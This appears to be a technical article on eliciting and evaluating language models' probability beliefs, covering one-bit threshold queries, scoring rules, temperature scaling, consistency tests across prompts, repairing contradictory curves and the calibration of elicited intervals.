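Calibration error here means the average gap between the token probability and how often events with that probability happen. When the probabilities are visible, the usual method sorts events into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and compares the probabilities in each bin with how often its events happen. One yes-or-no answer can't show whether an event belongs in that bin, but two random groups of events can show what the bin contains. In this invented example, the questioner tests one group at 0.6 and the other at 0.8.

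| | Tested at 0.6 | Tested at 0.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S at or above the threshold | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| S at or above the threshold, and the event happened | 35% | 24% | 11% |

So about 20% of all events are in the bin, and 11% are in the bin and happened. Using the bin's midpoint of 0.7 in place of the hidden probabilities, the questioner would expect 14%. The difference, −0.03, is a sign of overconfidence. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of these differences across all bins.

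This estimate approaches the true value as the number of events N grows, but slowly. The proven bound on its squared error falls as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible. If the errors follow these bounds, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many events instead of eight times as many. Convergence is slower because the events are split among thresholds, which leaves few at each one. The proof assumes that the frequency of events changes smoothly with S. A better one-bit method may exist.

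Proper scoring rules don't need bins. Plaud and colleagues start from a simple loss for a single threshold:

L_t(S, y) = y(1 − t) if S < t, and (1 − y)t if S ≥ t

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the loss of someone who acts whenever S is at least t, and who loses 1 − t for missing an event and t for a false alarm. A proper score is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds:

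score(S, y) = ∫ w(t) L_t(S, y) dt, for t from 0 to 1

w(t) is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

The questioner can therefore draw t at random between 0 and 1, make one query, and record 2L_t as an estimate of the Brier score. Suppose S = 0.6 and the event happens, so the true Brier score is 0.16. In 60% of draws, t is below 0.6 and the loss is zero. In the other 40%, t averages 0.8 and 2L_t averages 0.4. The overall average is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the estimate is unbiased.

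The random threshold adds variance of J/N to the average score over N events. For the Brier score, J is never more than 1/3, so with a thousand events the extra noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.018. For the logarithmic score, J is at most 1 if the model is calibrated, but confident mistakes can make it very large. J is an average over events, and an event that happens despite a token probability of 0.01 adds a term of about 78 to that average. Drawing more thresholds near 0 and 1, and giving each less weight, reduces this problem.

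### Correcting overconfidence with the same answers

Temperature scaling corrects a model's general overconfidence by multiplying all its log-odds by one number, α. With α = 0.5, a token probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The usual method picks the α that gives the best average logarithmic score on events with known outcomes.

One random threshold per event is also enough to choose α. Multiplying log-odds by a positive α keeps probabilities in the same order, so if S is above t, the rescaled S is above the rescaled t. Each answer can therefore be used to test every candidate α without another query. However, for any finite set of answers, the obvious estimate of the loss falls to zero as α approaches zero, so the search may choose an α that is far too small. Plaud and colleagues fix this by measuring each loss relative to that of a constant 50% forecast.

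They tested these methods on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU, a set of exam questions that they turned into true-or-false statements. To save computation, they calculated most of the one-bit answers from the models' logits. On average, temperature scaling with one query per example achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with visible probabilities. When they first recovered each probability by bisection, they needed five or six queries per example to do about as well.

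The next table shows the typical error of each method's estimate of calibration error on BoolQ.

| Model | Calibration error, visible probabilities | One threshold query | Stated confidence | Four sampled answers | Four bisection queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.009 |
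| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |

The comparison is unfair to stated confidence because the table counts any difference from the token probabilities as an error, even though a model's stated probabilities may be better calibrated. Sampling only a few answers makes a model look overconfident because, with one answer for example, the estimated probability is always 0 or 1. This hardly matters for Qwen, whose token probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1.

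With one query per example, the estimated Brier scores were within about 0.007 of their true values for every model on both sets of questions. The logarithmic score was harder to estimate. For Qwen on BoolQ, the typical error was about 1.15 with evenly spread thresholds and 0.26 with more thresholds near 0 and 1.

### From one event to a whole curve

These results are all about single events. To recover a belief distribution over bicycle ownership, a questioner can ask "Is ownership at or below x?" for several values of x and use bisection on the bias at each one. If greedy decoding gives the same output every time, this recovers the curve's five points in 25 queries, whereas estimating them from response frequencies takes 500 answers. Sampling temperature and top-p don't distort the result, because greedy decoding uses only the order of the scores.

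The resulting curve can fall as x increases because each x appears in a separate prompt. For example, the model could give "at or below 50" a lower token probability than "at or below 45". Isotonic regression would remove such drops, but a large one would mean that the answers don't come from one distribution.

Where an interface shows the probabilities of digits, a questioner can avoid thresholds altogether. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, have a model write every number with the same number of digits, starting with the largest place value. They consider only the ten digit tokens at each position and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. The chance that a two-digit number is above 35 is then

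P(first digit above 3) + P(first digit is 3) × P(second digit above 5, given a first digit of 3)

Suppose the bicycle model's first digit is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 0.19, 3 with probability 0.12, and higher with probability 0.69. When the first digit is 3, the second is above 5 half of the time. The chance that ownership is above 35 is then 0.69 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.75, so F(35) is 0.25. Computing this exact total for the 64 numbers from 36 to 99 requires only two sets of digit probabilities. For a six-digit number, which has a million possible values, it requires six.

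The same probabilities give quantiles directly. For the 25% quantile, the running total of first-digit probabilities is 0.19 after the digit 2 and 0.31 after the digit 3, so the first digit is 3. Getting from 0.19 to 0.25 takes another 0.06, which is half of the 0.12 probability for numbers starting with 3. The second digit is the one where the running total of second-digit probabilities, given a first digit of 3, reaches one half. That digit is 5, so the 25% quantile is 35.

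A curve built this way can't fall, because it adds up the probabilities of separate numbers. The prompt also contains no threshold that could shift the model's beliefs. But the questioner has to see the digit probabilities and make the model continue from a chosen first digit. Some models also normally write "35" as a single token, so the probability computed from separate digits may differ from the probability of that token.

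Yan and colleagues' results come from models they trained on the quantities in question. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B only on ranges and above-or-below reports. The squared gap between the model's cumulative distribution and the true one, summed over all values, was 0.0068, compared with 0.0038 after training on exact values. After such training, digit probabilities can therefore represent a distribution well, but an ordinary chat model may put nearly all its probability on one number, as Gu, Pang and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3.

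Thresholds are still useful for scoring distributions over many quantities. The *continuous ranked probability score* adds up the Brier scores for "at or below x" across all values of x. Yan and colleagues estimate it from a few random values of x. A questioner who draws both x and t at random could estimate it from one biased query per quantity. For quantities that run from 0 to 100, the estimate is 100 times the average of 2L_t.

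### Which interfaces still allow it?

OpenAI still lists logit bias among the settings of its chat interface, with a range of −100 to 100, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. When o3 and o4-mini were current, Microsoft listed logit bias, temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported in its documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure.

The method works best when a model answers without reasoning first, but this is no longer possible with the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn reasoning off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Developers can still turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's guide to those models, and OpenAI offers the same option for GPT-5.6. But the ban on requesting log-probabilities applies only when reasoning is on, so with reasoning off, a questioner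 may be able to read the token probabilities directly, without threshold queries.

Even if the interface allowed the bias on a reasoning model, the bias could disrupt the reasoning. Adding 50 to the logits of "Yes" and "No" at every step would make the model write those words instead of its reasoning. The interface would have to apply the bias only to the final answer.

Also, the test would measure the token probability of "Yes" after the model has reasoned, which may be close to 1 if the reasoning favoured "yes". Suppose the reasoning favours "yes" in 75% of runs, each ending with a token probability of 0.99, and "no" in the other 25%, each ending with 0.01. At any t between 0.01 and 0.99, the biased query returns "Yes" in 75% of runs, so changing t within this range reveals nothing and the questioner is again measuring response frequencies.

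### When the token probability is not the belief

Plaud and colleagues' data show that a token probability can change when there is no reason for the model's belief to change. Their prompts used A and B as labels for "true" and "false". Swapping the labels changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral, 20 for Llama, 6 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma.

They assigned the labels at random for each question, so the preference for a letter averages out over a large set. Random assignment doesn't help someone who wants the probability of one event, or one point on a curve, but that person can recover the probability under both labellings. If the preference adds a constant to one letter's logit, averaging the two log-odds removes it. For example, averaging the log-odds of 0.84 and 0.62 gives a probability of about 0.75.

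Exact readings could also help undo sharpening. Suppose training has multiplied a model's log-odds by five. A belief of 0.75 becomes a token probability of 0.996, and a belief of 0.90 becomes 0.99998. A hundred ordinary answers would probably all be "Yes" in both cases. Biased queries would reveal logit gaps of about 5.5 and 11. Dividing these by five and converting the results to probabilities gives back 0.75 and 0.90.

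This works only if the multiplier is the same for every question and the questioner knows its value. Temperature scaling can estimate the multiplier from known outcomes, but the corrected probabilities match the model's beliefs only if those beliefs were calibrated before the sharpening.

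## Do a model's threshold answers agree with one another?

Undoing the sharpening, like most of the methods so far, assumes that a single belief lies behind a model's answers. Bisection can't test this assumption. Each question falls inside the range that the earlier answers left open, so even random answers produce an estimate. A test needs extra questions whose answers could contradict the others. If a model answers yes to "Is the chance above 60%?", it should also answer yes at 40%. If it gives a 50% chance that bicycle ownership exceeds 50%, it should give at least a 50% chance that ownership exceeds 35%.

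### One event and nine thresholds

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test for single events, using decision questions. Each problem gives the model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, followed by a new case. The data determine the probability that the new case has a positive outcome, which ranges across problems from 2% to 98% in steps of two percentage points. In separate prompts, the model states this probability and decides whether to label the new case positive.

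The penalties for a false alarm and a miss always add up to 10. If a false alarm has a penalty of 7 and a miss has a penalty of 3, the positive label has the lower expected penalty when the probability is above 70%. Nine such pairs of penalties give thresholds from 10% to 90%. A model that acts on one probability should choose the positive label up to some threshold and the negative label at higher thresholds. The table shows how often the nine decisions had this single switch point.

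| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, reasoning | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
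| Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

With no features, the model only has to work out what share of 50 past outcomes were positive. Even so, GPT-5.5 without reasoning contradicted itself in about 15% of cases. Qwen did much worse, but still far better than random answers would. Random answers would be consistent about 2% of the time, because only 10 of the 512 possible sets of nine answers either never switch or switch once in the right direction.

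Nine thresholds locate a belief only to within 0.1. Models with beliefs of 0.62 and 0.68 give the same nine answers. Bisection would find the same range with at most four answers, so the extra questions mainly check whether the answers are consistent.

When the answers fail the check, the questioner can choose the switch point that contradicts the fewest of them, but there may be a tie. Suppose a model says yes at 10% and 20%, no at 30%, yes at 40%, and no at 50% and above. A belief between 20% and 30% contradicts only the yes at 40%, and a belief between 40% and 50% contradicts only the no at 30%. Repeating the questions at 30% and 40% could show which answer was the mistake.

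### A single switch point in the wrong place

Consistent answers can still imply the wrong belief. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's decisions matched those implied by its stated probability only 87% of the time. If the other 13% had been scattered at random among the nine thresholds, roughly 40% of cases would have had a single switch point. The actual figure was 82 to 90%, so most of the mismatches must have moved the switch point without creating a second one.

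The model seems to have misapplied the costs. Sun and colleagues removed the table of cases, gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability and asked for the decision again. Without reasoning, its decisions matched that probability 87.7% of the time, hardly better than before, although the model may not have fully accepted the number. With medium reasoning, the match rose from 98.4% to 100%. A chance question gives the threshold directly, so it avoids the cost arithmetic that a weaker model may get wrong.

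The switch points matched the stated probabilities most closely for the first three models in the table, and less closely for Llama 4 Scout, Qwen, and GPT-5.5 without reasoning. This comparison makes the inconsistent models look better than they are, because it can include only cases with a single switch point. It excludes more than half of the cases for Qwen with three features.

GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning had a single switch point in every case, but its decisions on the five-feature problems were suboptimal, with an average extra loss of 2.1% of the largest possible loss. In these problems, the true probability depends only on how many features are present, so the best method is to pool all past cases with the same number of features. The prompt doesn't include this fact, so a model could reasonably count only the cases that match the new one exactly, typically about five of the 50 cases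 with two features present. When Sun and colleagues scored the decisions against these exact-match frequencies, GPT-5.5's extra loss fell to almost nothing. The model apparently held a coherent belief based on a different reading of the data, and faithful recovery should return that belief.

Training can improve a model's stated probabilities much more than its decisions, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on a forecasting task in which it either stated the probability of serious hail or decided whether to issue a warning. They measured losses as a share of the largest possible loss. Rewarding accurate probabilities cut the loss from acting on the stated probability by 0.125. It cut the loss from the model's own decisions by 0.111 when the stated probability was still in the conversation, but by only 0.024 when the model decided in a separate conversation. Rewarding good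 decisions cut the loss from separate decisions by 0.184, but the loss from acting on the stated probability by only 0.020. If the decisions and stated probabilities had come from one number, each kind of training should have improved both substantially.

### One hidden number behind 16 prompts

The hidden number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each event had to predict many kinds of answer. Of their 16 prompts, one asked for a numerical probability, two asked the model to choose among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision. One of the decision prompts gave no rule for deciding. The other 12 tested thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, stating each one as a probability, as a bet and as a pair of costs.

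For each decision prompt, they modelled the chance q of acting, given a hidden belief z, as

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)), with β > 0

The model is equally likely to act or not act when ln(z/(1 − z)) = −α/β. For example, if α = 1.386 and β = 2, the two are equally likely at a belief of z = 1/3. The model would then act 80% of the time at a belief of 0.5 and 20% of the time at a belief of 0.2. A larger β makes the change more abrupt.

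This formula requires only that a stronger belief makes the model more likely to act, not that the switch point matches the instructions. A model told to act at 20% that always waits until 33.3% would fit perfectly, but a questioner who assumed it followed the instruction would record a belief of 33.3% as 20%. Smolin and Wilder also fitted a stricter version, in which the decision depends on the distance between the belief and the instructed threshold. They fitted it to two of the three framings, or two of the three subject areas, and predicted decisions in the third. These predictions explained about 60 to 80% of the variation in decisions for the strongest models but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

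Using two hidden numbers per event, or a more flexible curve instead of the formula, barely changed the predictions. This supports the idea that a single degree of belief drives the answers about each event. The best models' stated probabilities already capture over 90% of that belief's predictive power, so asking more questions about the same event would add little.

The evidence is weaker for high probabilities, since no instructed threshold was above 33.3%. The analysis also describes patterns across hundreds of cases and, unlike Sun and colleagues' test, doesn't check whether the answers about each event have a single switch point.

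### Do decisions contain information that stated probabilities omit?

Yamin and colleagues looked for such omissions in GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models received descriptions of 200 patients in each of four medical settings. For each patient, a model stated the probability of a condition and, in a separate context, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and setting, the decision contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability did not.

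To measure how much information the decisions added, Yamin and colleagues predicted the diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Including the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models. Only the averages for Llama and for GPT-5 with high reasoning were clearly above zero. The decisions still added information after the stated probabilities were recalibrated.

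Random variation in the stated probability could also produce an omission of this kind, even if the model isn't holding back knowledge. Suppose a model states a number that is randomly 10 points above or below its belief. The patients given a stated probability of 30% are then a mixture of those it believes have a 20% risk and those it believes have a 40% risk. A decision in a separate context still depends on the belief, so it helps tell the two groups apart. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient would reduce this effect. If the decision still improved the prediction after that, random variation would not fully explain the omission.

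Smolin and Wilder's results fit the noise explanation. They repeated the test using the belief inferred from all 16 responses, which averages out much of the noise. For highly capable models, the remaining omissions were below 5% of the event's overall frequency. But each decision also contributed to the inferred belief, which makes the omissions look smaller.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the data were consistent with no change between some neighbouring probability levels. Decisions moved the wrong way in one combination, Llama on children with fever.

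Another of their tests checked whether a model's stated probabilities were consistent with one another. A model's probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of its probabilities of disease given each possible value of an unknown attribute, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. For example, if it gives a 40% chance of disease with high blood sugar and 10% without, and a 50% chance of high blood sugar, its overall probability of disease should be 25%. The models were usually much further from this rule than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here, so a model whose answers about one event agree may still give inconsistent probabilities for related events.

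### One quantity and several values

A belief distribution requires the probabilities of related events to be consistent with one another. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this by asking for stated probabilities at six thresholds of the same quantity. One of their ten series asked whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026. To be consistent, the probability given for a higher threshold can't exceed the probability given for a lower one.

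In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance of Russia controlling at least 70% and an 80% chance of it controlling at least 75%. Anyone who could trade at those odds would be guaranteed a profit. A trader could buy a contract for $0.60 that pays $1 if Russia holds at least 70%, sell one for $0.80 that pays $1 if it holds at least 75%, and keep the $0.20 difference. If Russia holds 75% or more, the two payouts cancel out, and if it holds less than 70%, neither contract pays. If it holds at least 70% but less than 75%, the trader gains another dollar.

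Filbry and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, and whether two wordings of the same event get the same probability. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B on ten scenarios for each of the three rules. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the models' answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule.

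This test counts contradictions of any size, so even a model with a coherent underlying curve would often fail it. Suppose the model's six underlying probabilities are 5 percentage points apart, and each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each neighbouring pair will be in the right order about 76% of the time, and fewer than a quarter of series will have all six answers in order.

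The contradictions may be small on average. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of future events, and generated related questions for each. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast every question separately. In series where each event included the next, the average violation between neighbouring forecasts was 1.9 percentage points, counting pairs in the right order as zero. Forecasts for an event and its opposite were much less consistent, and their sum typically missed 100% by about 22 points.

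Yuan and colleagues also averaged ten runs of each question to help separate random variation from lasting contradictions. If the violations in series came only from independent noise around a coherent curve, averaging should have reduced their size by at least 68%. It reduced them by 53%, so some of the contradictions were systematic. For sums of probabilities, averaging would have cut the squared error by 90% if noise were the only cause. It cut the error by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Averaging repeated answers will therefore not make all of a model's probabilities consistent.

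### Asking in one conversation

The contradictions mostly disappeared when Filbry and colleagues asked all the questions about a scenario in one conversation. Gemini broke the rules in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in only one. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability, but have no persistent representation shared between conversations to keep their answers consistent.

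A coherent series of answers from one conversation may still misrepresent the model's beliefs. Filbry and colleagues always started with the easiest threshold and moved to harder ones, with the earlier answers visible. To stay consistent, the model only had to avoid raising its previous number. If its first answer was 60%, the curve would stay at or below 60%, even if a separate conversation would have produced 80% for a harder threshold. Asking in the opposite order, or starting from a random threshold, would show how much the curve depends on the first answer.

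A model can see the related questions and still contradict itself. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 could see the original forecasts and reasoning for all the related questions but revised its forecasts one at a time. The violations in series fell by only 2%. When it revised all the forecasts together, with the rules listed in the prompt, it removed every contradiction.

Asking each threshold question in a fresh context prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it also removes what seems to make the answers consistent. The questioner can still measure the inconsistency. In the bicycle example, asking chance questions at five ownership values and nine probabilities takes 45 answers. Each ownership value should have a single switch point, and the switch point for "at or below x" should never fall as x rises. None of the experiments above ran this test with yes-or-no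 answers. Thresholds 0.1 apart would also miss small contradictions, such as F(35) = 0.28 and F(40) = 0.22, which both lie between 0.2 and 0.3.

### The same event through different interfaces

Asking about one event in two formats can produce contradictions much larger than run-to-run noise. Chen and Li built 1,000 small artificial worlds with exact probabilities and tested the Jev decision service and three small models. Given the same evidence, the model stated the probability of an event directly in one format and divided the probability between two options describing the event and its opposite in the other.

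The table shows the average gap between the two formats and how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite were from adding up to 1. The fourth column compares the event's probability with the total probability of the separate outcomes that make it up.

| Model | Gap between formats | Event and opposite | Event and sum of its parts | Decisions that changed with the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
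| Jev | 0.194 | 0.093 | 0.175 | 32.8% |
| Kev | 0.063 | 0.506 | 0.355 | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, base | 0.214 | 0.116 | 0.245 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, posttrained | 0.113 | 0.800 | 0.284 | 34.2% |

The models had to decide whether to answer or defer, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for deferring. The base Qwen model's decisions never changed because it always deferred. Jev's answers differed by 0.019 on average when the same request was repeated, about a tenth of its gap between formats.

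The comparison with the sum of the parts matters most for a belief distribution, because a questioner can find F(50) either by asking directly whether ownership is at or below 50 or by adding up the probabilities of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and so on up to 50. For these models, the equivalent figures differed by 0.175 to 0.355 on average. Frontier models may be more consistent, but thresholds and ranges may still give different curves.

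Some of the contradictions depended on superficial features of the prompt. For both Kev and the posttrained Qwen model, the probabilities of an event and its opposite always added up to more than 1. When Chen and Li swapped the order and labels of the yes and no options for Qwen, the sum's average distance from 1 fell from 0.800 to 0.440.

Kev had the lowest average error against the true probabilities, despite being far less consistent than Jev about an event and its opposite. Agreement is a limited test of accuracy because two answers can share the same error. In the earlier example, Jev gave 0.84 and 0.97 for an event whose true probability was about 0.694. Because these answers differ by 0.13, their average error must be at least 0.065, but it was actually 0.211. Across the four models, the lower bound calculated this way was only 11 to 52% of the average error.

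### Repairing the curve

A questioner can always turn contradictory answers into a valid curve. The simplest method is projection, which finds the valid set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the answers. For nested events, this is isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring answers that are out of order.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both forecasts to 0.45. If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse.

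However, moving the forecasts to the nearest pair that obeys the rule can't increase the total squared error over the two events. The move never takes the forecasts further from any pair that obeys the rule, and the actual outcomes are such a pair, since nobody wins by 5% without winning by 1%.

| Result | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5% or more | 0.610 | 0.605 |
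| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Does not win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The guarantee applies to the total squared error, so the error on a single event can still rise. If the candidate doesn't win by 1%, for example, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.160 to 0.2025. The total improvement may also be tiny, and projection can't help at all when the answers are in order but all wrong in the same direction. If a model's whole bicycle curve is 15 points too far to the right, the curve is already valid and projection leaves it unchanged.

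Yuan and colleagues compared projection with other ways of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts. They scored accuracy on the original questions but not on the related ones they had generated. For their own method, they trained Qwen3.6 35B to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for the related questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations within series |
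|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 revises the related forecasts together | +4.0% | −100% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model, forecasts without reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |
| Trained model, forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Trained model, forecasts and reasoning, no training for consistency | −9.7% | −37% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were among the least accurate. Letting the trained model read the reasoning behind the forecasts helped much more, probably because it could then judge which forecasts had better support. Training for consistency made the forecasts more consistent but did not improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work by Paleka and colleagues as showing that consistency correlates with accuracy. The two results can both hold, because a well-informed forecaster may be consistent as a result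 of being accurate, while forcing consistency on a poor forecaster adds no new evidence.

For faithful recovery, projection makes sense if the model has a coherent curve and the contradictions come from noise around it. How far projection moves the points gives some indication of whether this is true. With 100 independent answers per point, the standard error is at most 0.05, so a projection that moves several points by 0.15 is probably removing a real contradiction, not just noise.

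## Are the recovered distributions calibrated, and do other methods do better?

A curve without contradictions can still be wrong. To check, a questioner needs the model's curves for many quantities with known values, and a way to compare each curve with the true value.

### Scoring a curve against the truth

Coverage tests only one interval per curve. If a model's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time, all the misses could still be on the same side. The *probability integral transform* tests the whole curve by evaluating F at the true value. If bicycle ownership is actually 35%, the result is F(35) = 0.25. Over many quantities, a calibrated model's results spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near both ends, the curves are too narrow, and if they cluster only near 0, the model's values are too high.

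Neither check rewards sharpness. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the sum of Brier scores over every threshold, rewards both calibration and sharpness:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the true value, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose true ownership is 35%. At x = 20, the model's probability of 0.10 should have been 0, so the squared gap is 0.01. At x = 50, its probability of 0.50 should have been 1, so the squared gap is 0.25. Adding up the squared gaps from 0 to 100, with straight lines between the known points, gives a score of 9.2. The score has the same units as the quantity, and for a single-number answer it equals the distance from the truth, as *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) explains. A model that answers "50" with complete certainty therefore scores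 15.

| True ownership | Score of the bicycle curve | Score of a certain "50" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 0 |
| 35% or 65% | 9.2 | 15 |
| 20% or 80% | 19.0 | 30 |
| Average over towns that vary as the curve predicts | 13.0 | 18.5 |

A questioner who knows only a few quantiles can roughly approximate the score by averaging a penalty for each one. For the quantile at level α, the penalty is its distance from the truth, multiplied by 2α if the truth is above it and by 2(1 − α) if the truth is below. With a true value of 35, the five bicycle quantiles have penalties of 3, 0, 15, 15 and 9. These average 8.4, compared with the exact score of 9.2. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) uses this method and notes that quantiles from 10% to 90% leave out the outer tails. Two curves that differ only in those tails get the same score.

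### What models give when asked directly

Models' intervals are usually far too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a benchmark of questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Across three small models, 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the true answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time, respectively.

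Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven newer models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, Opus's intervals would have to be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage, and Haiku's about 16 times. More reasoning made intervals wider on average but did not reliably improve coverage.

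The question's wording may explain some of this. Hobor and colleagues' example asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey statistic, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, which is only about three percentage points either way in a survey of 1,000 people. A model could give that margin correctly while being much less sure of the percentage itself.

Results for the newest models come from a different task, in which models analyse data and estimate the effect of one variable on another (*CausalDS*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time, and interval calibration was the weakest area for every model. These intervals depend partly on the statistical method the model chose, so they are less direct evidence about its beliefs than answers from memory.

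Models also do poorly when they give whole distributions. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), Renda, Ross and colleagues had models choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes. They divided each model's CRPS by that of a distribution based on five random records from the data, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse.

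| Model | Salaries | Health | Company finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.42 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| o3-mini | 3.17 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.50 | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 3.31 | 1.86 | 1.10 |

Renda and colleagues also counted how many true values fell in each quarter of the model's distribution, a coarse version of the probability integral transform. More than 25% of the true values fell in the lowest quarter, so the models tended to overestimate. Hobor and colleagues found the opposite on percentages from the same US health survey, where the models' median answer was 18% and the true median was 40%. The direction of the error therefore depends on the questions, and a correction based on one set of questions could make the estimates for another set worse.

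Forecasts of future values have similar problems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a simulated strategy game and asked them to forecast later values, such as a civilization's treasury, at the same five quantile levels as in the bicycle example. For the most distant turns, about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10% quantile, when only a tenth should have. The models also ranked differently on these forecasts than on yes-or-no events in the same game, so skill at predicting single events doesn't guarantee good distributions.

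### Other ways to get the curve

Token probabilities gave better coverage in Epstein and colleagues' test. They read GPT-4o mini's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, then selected powers of ten, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passed the target. The interval ran from the lowest selected power to the highest.

They compared the intervals using the Winkler score, which is an interval's width plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value. The penalty is 20 times the size of the miss for a 90% interval and 200 times for a 99% interval. Lower scores are better.

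| Stated level | Coverage, direct request | Coverage, token probabilities | Winkler score, direct request | Winkler score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

At the 90% level, the token intervals contained the truth more often but scored worse, because their extra width added more penalty than their better coverage removed. Building the intervals from whole powers of ten also raises coverage, because the last power added usually takes the total probability well past the target. The test covered only GPT-4o mini, an old model, because the other two models' interfaces did not expose enough token probabilities.

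Repeated sampling needs only the model's ordinary answers, but it can miss most of the distribution. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) repeatedly asked Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for flights from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, the model gave the same destination every time. The paper estimates that even at settings that produce more varied answers, sampling would need thousands of calls to measure small probabilities reliably.

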